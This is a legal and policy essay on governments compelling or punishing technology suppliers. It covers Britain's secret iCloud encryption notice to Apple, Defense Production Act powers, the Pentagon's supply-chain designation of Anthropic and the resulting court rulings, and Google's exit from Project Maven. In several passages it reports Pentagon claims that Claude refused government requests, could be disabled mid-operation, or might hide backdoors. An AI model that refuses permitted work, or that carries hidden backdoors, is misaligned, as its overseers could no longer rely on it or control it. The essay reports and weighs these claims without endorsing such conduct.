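A court filing that August suggested that the notice applied to iCloud users everywhere, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The filing set out facts that the court would assume for the sake of argument, because the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. The notice did not permit bulk surveillance. Officials would still need a warrant aimed at particular people, organizations or premises, though one warrant could cover many people in a single investigation.

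The US government objected that Britain's worldwide demand threatened the privacy of Americans. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But in September Britain issued a new notice that covered only users in Britain, and British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw. The US objection had narrowed the notice but had not helped the users it still covered.

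Apple's first legal challenge lapsed when circumstances changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled on whether the Home Office could keep the notice secret (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice and rejected the argument that saying so would harm national security, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

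They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that Britain can't order the interception of communications abroad, that the 2016 Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights. Apple also complains that it was inadequately consulted and treated worse than other technology companies. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the notice stands in the meantime and that British users still can't turn on the feature.

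Whether Apple has obeyed the order depends partly on what counts as obeying. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, while Digitec reports Apple's claim that it never carried out the order. Both can be true, because without the feature Apple holds the keys to British users' backups and can answer a warrant without building anything new. Apple refused to weaken the product in secret and instead withdrew the feature openly, so customers could at least see what they had lost.

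A British government spokesperson defended the notice, saying that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Britain does have a statute, warrants and a tribunal, which people who want the law to bind both government and companies should count in its favor. But the government refused for almost two years to say whether the notice existed, which made it hard for voters to judge how it was using the law.

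Secrecy also limited oversight by legislators in other countries. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

An American official who wanted to compel an AI developer would probably not start with the All Writs Act, because an order under it must support an existing court case. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president act without a case. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands.

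The least controversial power lets the president require a developer that is short of computing capacity to serve a defense order before its other customers. The government routinely uses this power in military purchasing, including for software. The power does not extend to changing the product.

The broader powers let the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used them to divide metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has documented how little the government has used the allocation power since then. Because it is so rarely used, courts have had few chances to say how far it extends.

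If the president ordered a developer to supply its existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, because the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) and abilities would be unchanged. The developer could answer that its usage policy is part of the service it sells and that it offers no unrestricted version, so the government is demanding a new product.

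The distinction matters because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers products that a company doesn't already make. Some federal agencies have said it does. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Act's regulations offer some support for both views. A company may normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

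Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government on this demand because the allocation power is broadly worded. That reading of the text seems right, although a court might hesitate to treat a ban on surveillance the same way as a delivery date.

Compelling a developer to retrain a model to remove its limits would be harder to justify, because the developer would have to make something it had chosen not to make, as Apple would have in San Bernardino. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. The developer could rely on the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges are skeptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. The Court had recently used the doctrine against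 the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

The government would still have a better case than the FBI had in 2016. Orenstein objected that Congress had not given the courts the power prosecutors wanted, but Congress plainly did authorize some compulsion in the Defense Production Act, and the remaining dispute is over how much it authorized.

Compelled speech would come up again. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of online platforms' decisions about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. A developer could argue that training a model to refuse certain tasks is an editorial choice. The government could reply that a model sorting intercepted messages for an agency is a tool, and that its refusals are product features. No court has settled which argument is right, and the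 answer might differ between a public chatbot and a model that analyzes drone video.

Lawyers disagreed about what the government wanted when Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thought the government most likely wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture.

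If these readings of the law are right, limits in a contract are the easiest for the government to override, because overriding them doesn't require the company to build anything. Limits trained into a model are better protected. Rozenshtein's earlier theory of corporate resistance favored contractual limits, since they leave elected officials more room to decide. A developer that wants a durable limit therefore has a reason to train it into the model, even though people who object to such limits on democratic grounds would find that hardest to accept.

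Compelled retraining would also be hard to enforce, because training a model takes skilled judgment and a judge would struggle to tell an honest failure from a half-hearted effort. A court can much more easily check whether a factory owner has delivered a thousand tons of copper. The government can compel a company, but it would find it much harder to make particular researchers stay and do their best work. In March 2016 the New York Times reported that some Apple engineers were discussing whether to refuse the work or quit if the FBI won.

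A company that received a formal order would still have strong reasons to obey it at first. The Act makes willful disobedience a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is much smaller than the one Yahoo faced, but individuals could go to prison. Rozenshtein expects a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. The developer might eventually win, but the government could use the model in the meantime unless the court acted quickly.

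Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran through September 2026, so any order after that would need another extension. But Baker notes that officials can sometimes bring a company to an agreement just by having such authority, without using it. Anthropic did not give way, and Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to punish the company instead.

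## Whether the state can punish a refusal: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The punishment went far beyond ending a contract. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, winning most of its case in California but losing in the D.C. Circuit.

### How the negotiations failed

Before the dispute, the Department appeared to trust Anthropic. It had used Claude since 2024, and its counterintelligence agency had cleared the company for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to an August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

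The Department made its "all lawful uses" demand that fall, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The clause would also have covered its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic would not give up its two limits.

From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described these private exchanges as consistently respectful.

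The two sides were less patient in public. Amodei published his essay on government abuse of AI and discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. He also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act.

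These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous for military systems and the other that it is too valuable for the military to give up. Hegseth may only have been bargaining, and negotiators often make several threats at once. But the law lets a secretary exclude a supplier to reduce a security risk, not to get a better contract.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

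### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He called it a "woke" company run by "Leftwing nut jobs". He ordered most agencies to stop using its technology immediately but gave the Department and some others six months to phase Claude out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

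A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He claimed its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the supply chain risk designation, banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and called the decision final.

Other agencies moved quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders instead of waiting out the phase-out period. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has nothing to do with national defense, also ended all use of Anthropic's products.

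The formal paperwork came afterward. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on March 2 explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth made the designations under two statutes on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

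### The Department's reasons

Michael's memorandum argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Department would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

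According to the memorandum, the risk grew in stages. It rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, Michael wrote, Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract clearly allowed.

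In a later court declaration, Michael explained what he meant by an approval role. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department on December 4 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Both descriptions could fit the same offer. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible because it was willing to consider exceptions. But an officer who had to call Anthropic during an attack would be asking a company for permission, and in Michael's hypersonic missile example, there would be no time to call.

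The overseas operation is harder to assess. It was apparently the Maduro raid. Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports that identified it that way, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState. The record before Lin did not show whether the Anthropic executive who raised the matter with a vendor doubted that Claude could do the work or objected to the operation itself. Michael described no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the Department before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection.

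The D.C. Circuit majority took the episode more seriously. It said a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred Claude's use in the operation had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed. Michael's memorandum, however, said the contract clearly allowed the use. If both sides agreed on that, the executive's question was more a reason for annoyance than for fear that Claude would fail.

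The government failed to support some of its technical claims during the litigation. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. By March 24 he was discussing only the danger that Anthropic would hide something in a future model. The government offered nothing to contradict Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

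The remaining claim was that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its rivals. The government cited a February 27 message from Amodei to his employees, in which he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement with the Department "safety theater" and accused both of them of "straight up lies". The message might well make an official distrust Amodei, but it became public on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, so it can't have been one of Hegseth's reasons.

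### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that give the danger similar names but define it differently. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010, when it worried that foreign governments and others would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military networks. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

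| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the law | The defense secretary, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for covered information technology |
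| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security need |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

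Anthropic filed two cases, both on March 9, because the rules about where to sue required it to take its section 4713 challenge directly to the appeals court. It brought its section 3252 challenge in San Francisco, along with its complaints about Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive one of the determinations, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it sued.

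The differences in wording matter for a supplier that is open about its limits. Suppose a company sells the government translation software and states in its brochure that the software won't translate instructions for making nerve gas. It would be odd to call this company an adversary that subverts its own product. But it is legally a person, and it has deliberately limited what the software does. The central question in the D.C. Circuit was whether that counts as manipulating the product.

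### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26, Lin suspended all of the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her broadest finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

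The government argued that the dispute was about a contract. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when the company refused the clause. It said they would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government also said in a court filing that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared the company the designation. Michael's memorandum also listed hostility in the press as a reason for the designation.

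She also relied on timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. This is weaker evidence, because February 27 was also Hegseth's deadline for accepting the clause, so a punishment for refusing would have come at the same time. The memorandum's complaints about the press are much better evidence, because they show that an official counted public criticism as part of the risk.

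Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses contractors than when it regulates citizens. Lin held that this more lenient standard did not apply, because the government had done more than end a contract. It had barred Anthropic from work with every agency and told private companies to avoid Anthropic. She added that the government would lose even under the lenient standard. When she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

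Anthropic also won on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. Lin compared the case to a 1971 Supreme Court decision about a law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers, which made it illegal to sell them alcohol. That label damaged a person's reputation and took away a legal right. Calling Anthropic a security risk did the same, since the company could no longer compete for federal work. The government therefore owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was an emergency. Lin thought this would have helped, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could interfere with Claude during an operation.

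Lin held that a company does not become an adversary under section 3252 by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The Department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth declared, without discussing any less intrusive measures, that none were available, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion the statute requires. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext for a decision Hegseth had already announced.

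The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorized the ban, but asked Lin to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote, which she declined to do. A contractor that read the order could reasonably fear losing its next contract if it kept working with Anthropic.

Lin struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the unlawful orders. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no part in the punishment. Her remedy also left the Department free to stop using Claude through ordinary procurement.

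### The appeals court's ruling

The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued, weighing "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. According to *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), which reproduces part of the order, the panel already identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

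At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. The court ruled for the government on September 25, with Katsas writing the majority opinion, Rao joining it and Henderson dissenting. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split was not along party lines.

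Anthropic had argued that section 4713 is aimed at wrongdoing. The statute lists sabotage and malicious functions before it mentions anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which suggests that the manipulation must also be hostile. Katsas disagreed, noting that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word does not always imply a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered.

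ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252, because the word "adversary" in that statute implies hostility. Only one of the two designations was lawful, though both covered the same company and conduct.

Katsas had some support in the statute's text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it had written "adversary" eight years earlier, and judges usually assume such a change means something. But his reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Few readers would think a rule covering anyone who might "vandalize, maliciously damage or otherwise alter" a building was aimed at its architect. Under his reading, almost any supplier could meet the definition, because nearly all software contains restrictions that its maker chose. The main protection left in the statute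 is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that nothing milder would work, and the majority accepted Hegseth's judgment on that.

The majority thought the facts supported him too. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and the overseas operation had raised doubts about the contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had already resolved the problems behind those refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could supply new versions.

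On due process, the majority held that the Department had told Anthropic about the exclusion promptly and given it a fair chance to object afterward. Section 4713 lets the Department act before hearing objections when the need is urgent. Anthropic replied that an urgent danger was hard to reconcile with the demand that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Department may have needed that time to replace a tool its staff were using, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't have taken a week to hear from Anthropic before excluding it.

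The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. This contradicts Lin's finding about motive, and Michael's memorandum contains evidence for both findings. Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it talked to the press. The refusal seems enough to explain why the Department would stop using Claude, but it does not explain why Trump and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies and agencies that had no part in the contract.

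### Who took Anthropic's side

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court and one, from Thayer, supported the government. The number of briefs has little bearing on the law, but they came from an unusually wide range of people. The free-speech brief came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. Separate briefs came from a group of 149 former judges, from Rozenshtein, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

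In the California case, Lin drew on similar briefs to consider how the punishment might affect others. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told her that the punishment threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand how the technology could go wrong. Trade associations reported that their members feared the same treatment. These groups have an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors. But Lin also thought their members were the intended audience when the government publicly made an example of Anthropic.

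### What the Department still enforces

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on November 18. Such rehearings are rare and require the agreement of a majority of the court's active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and the court may still let this ruling stand. It had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

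Meanwhile the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's order prevents the agencies from reviving Hegseth's wider ban. A company that builds logistics software for the Army therefore has to keep Claude out of that project but can still use it to build software for an airline.

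The line may be harder to find in practice. A contractor might buy another company's tool without knowing it uses Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for such indirect uses and be careful about what they certify to the government. A cautious contractor might stop using Claude altogether, which would give the Department some of what Hegseth's unlawful ban was meant to achieve.

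The government had appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to the same National Law Review article, written after the September decision, there had been no further action in the California case since Lin's permanent order.

### What the refusal cost

The contract Anthropic risked was worth far less than the punishment could cost it. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin that if the full punishment took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

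In response to the designation, one partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the designation, and investors were worried. Law firms warned contractors to reconsider their relationships with the company.

It is less clear how much money Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case says the Department canceled its contracts with the company after the designation, but the government told Lin it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government also cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and said the company's valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight, because her order had suspended most of the punishment in March.

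She was right that the growth doesn't show what the whole punishment would have done. But Anthropic grew while the exclusion under section 4713 was in force, so it could apparently survive losing the Department as a customer. Even the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld could put a smaller developer out of business if, for example, $40 million of the $50 million it earns each year comes from military work.

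Anthropic also had something the government wanted. On April 7 it announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials held talks about working together, which Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News outlets reported around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it.

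Lin thought the government would not seek such help from a company it believed might sabotage its systems. The government gave her no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction. Katsas's reading of section 4713 may explain it, because it does not require anyone to think that Anthropic is hostile. The government could want Mythos to defend computer networks, a use Anthropic does not object to, and still not want a weapons system to depend on Claude. The NSA's reported use is harder to explain, because the agency is part of the Department that had just excluded Anthropic's products.

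The talks suggest that a company with a much better product can refuse the government and still keep some government business. They also suggest that the government did not intend to cut itself off from Anthropic as completely as Trump had announced. A developer whose product the government could easily do without could take no reassurance from either point.

### What the next company would face

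If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Department can exclude a supplier whose product contains deliberate restrictions without showing that the supplier means any harm. Other agencies could use the same statute. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A company considering a refusal would have to plan for losing not only the disputed contract but all its work with the agency, including work as a subcontractor.

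The ruling would also change where a careful developer puts its limits. Training a limit into a model protects the limit better against compulsion, but it also makes the developer easier to exclude, because Katsas relied on Anthropic's training to find that the company manipulates Claude. A developer that kept its limits entirely in its contracts might have a better defense under section 4713.

If the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, how well the ruling protects the next company that refuses would depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling that section 4713 requires some hostile purpose would protect any supplier that is open about its restrictions. A First Amendment ruling would most help suppliers that explain their refusals in public, because the Constitution protects criticism of the government much more clearly than it protects a refusal to sell. A company that kept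 its refusal quiet to avoid a fight would find it harder to prove that the government had punished it for speaking.

A ruling on procedure alone would help least, because the Department could give proper notice, discuss milder measures, let the company respond and then exclude it again. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the government had labeled Hesai a Chinese military company without giving it a fair chance to respond. The judges sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place in the meantime.

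Lin's ruling could also be overturned on appeal. That would be worse for the next company than losing in the D.C. Circuit, because it could allow government-wide bans and perhaps pressure on private customers. While her ruling stands, officials who want to punish a refusal have to use narrower powers. But the ruling came six months after the orders, and a company with less money or a less valuable product might have given in before then.

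Anthropic and the government could still settle, as they nearly did in March, according to Michael's email. Anthropic might then get its contracts back, but a settlement would normally leave the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 in place for everyone else. The next company to refuse would know that the government can lawfully exclude it and that Anthropic ended its own exclusion by settling.

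## Whether another supplier steps in: Google and Project Maven

A government that can't compel a supplier, or doesn't want the trouble of punishing one, can look for a willing replacement. The company remains free to refuse, but the government may still carry on as planned. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, so its case shows what can happen over a longer period than the Anthropic dispute has lasted so far.

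### What Google supplied

The Department launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The project's staff wanted to begin with something AI could already do, so they chose computer vision, software that learns to recognize objects in images. They asked companies to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones and better target air strikes on the Islamic State.

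Google won the work in September 2017 through a contractor called ECS Federal, which kept Google's name out of public view. Google's software picked out objects in low-resolution video and flagged images for a person to check. Google later said that the overall purpose was to save lives. That could be true even if the software also helped aim bombs, since an analyst who can tell a military truck from a bus can target the truck without hitting the bus.

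Google executives played the project down to employees as a $9 million contract. But The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

### How staff ended the contract

After journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018), and the count later passed 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed their own letter.

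The employees expected to hear that other companies would do the work anyway. They answered that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon didn't make the project "any less risky for Google", given its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its reach into billions of people's lives (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). Their argument was about what their own company should take part in and whether users would still trust it, so it holds even if the Department can replace Google the next day.

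On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She reportedly said the backlash had been bad for Google. Six days later, the company published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it still sold the military cybersecurity, office software and healthcare services. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the necessary security certifications. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project* added that Google would have bid for parts of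 the contract if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers.

### Who took over Maven

As the contract was about to end, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over. He also said that company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to The Intercept (2019). Google stopped building the software but was prepared to rent computers to the company that replaced it.

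AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, reported in December 2019 that Palantir had succeeded Google on Maven. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in. The Department of Defense had nine months' notice before Google's contract ended, and no public account describes a gap in the work. According to Breaking Defense (2019), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's former head, called the collaboration "very successful" while seated beside Google's Kent Walker at a conference in November 2019.

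The program then grew much larger. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, after the Army had asked for one bid and received one. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Department raised the ceiling a year later by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, because officials expected many more military users. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows about $329 million committed so far. Spread evenly over five years, the ceiling comes to $255 million a year, almost exactly what Google had once hoped to earn from Maven.

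Besides labeling video, the system now combines drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, suggests which forces could strike a target, and lets the user order the strike. NATO acquired a version in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, but bases this on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made the system a permanent program in the Department's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

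In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. In earlier exercises, an Army team of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People who defend refusal worry about this reduction in staff because far fewer people now have to agree before the military can strike.

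Google's refusal therefore didn't stop Maven, and there is no sign that it slowed the program. Google had some of the world's best computer vision researchers, and the software might have improved faster with their help, but nobody can measure that. The refusal did mean that Google's employees didn't have to do work that many of them thought was wrong. It also led the company to publish limits that lasted more than six years.

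Google's withdrawal from Maven may also have reduced public oversight. Soon after the controversy, the Department began to exempt Maven from reporters' freedom of information requests, and the program's budget is classified, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The work also moved from a company whose employees objected to it to one that had built its business serving intelligence agencies and the military. The new supplier was less likely to refuse if the Department later wanted something more troubling from Maven.

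### How three companies dropped their bans

Google returned to military work gradually. In November 2019 Walker said the company was "eager to do more", but did not say it would return to Maven, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). In December 2022 Google and three other companies won shares of the contract replacing JEDI, which was worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

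That July the Department's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Google's Gemini model became available on GenAI.mil several months before ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added in August 2026. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to supply its models for classified work.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with narrower rules that still barred customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. By that December, it was working with Anduril on defenses against drones.

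Meta's ban was different because anyone can download its Llama models and run them without the company's help. Llama's license forbade military use and espionage. This kept out American contractors, who complied with the license, but Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an old version of Llama for military purposes. A few days later, in November 2024, Meta made an exception for US defense and intelligence agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

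### Why they changed their minds

Money doesn't explain Google's involvement very well. Even if the company earned the full $200 million from its 2025 contract in one year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of its parent company's 2024 revenue. Google may have hoped for larger contracts later, as it did with Maven. Money probably mattered more to OpenAI. Breaking Defense (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as turning to defense because they needed "a commercial home" for their products.

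Competition with other American companies made refusal look futile and costly. Google had watched Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon take over the work it gave up, and Palantir built a large business on it. Competition with China gave executives a public reason to change course, but it is hard to say how far it persuaded them, because it was also a convenient reason to give.

Politics mattered too, but the Trump administration doesn't fully explain why companies relaxed their limits on military work. OpenAI dropped its ban a year before Trump returned to office, and Meta changed its policy the day before he won the election. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defense work more respectable in Silicon Valley.

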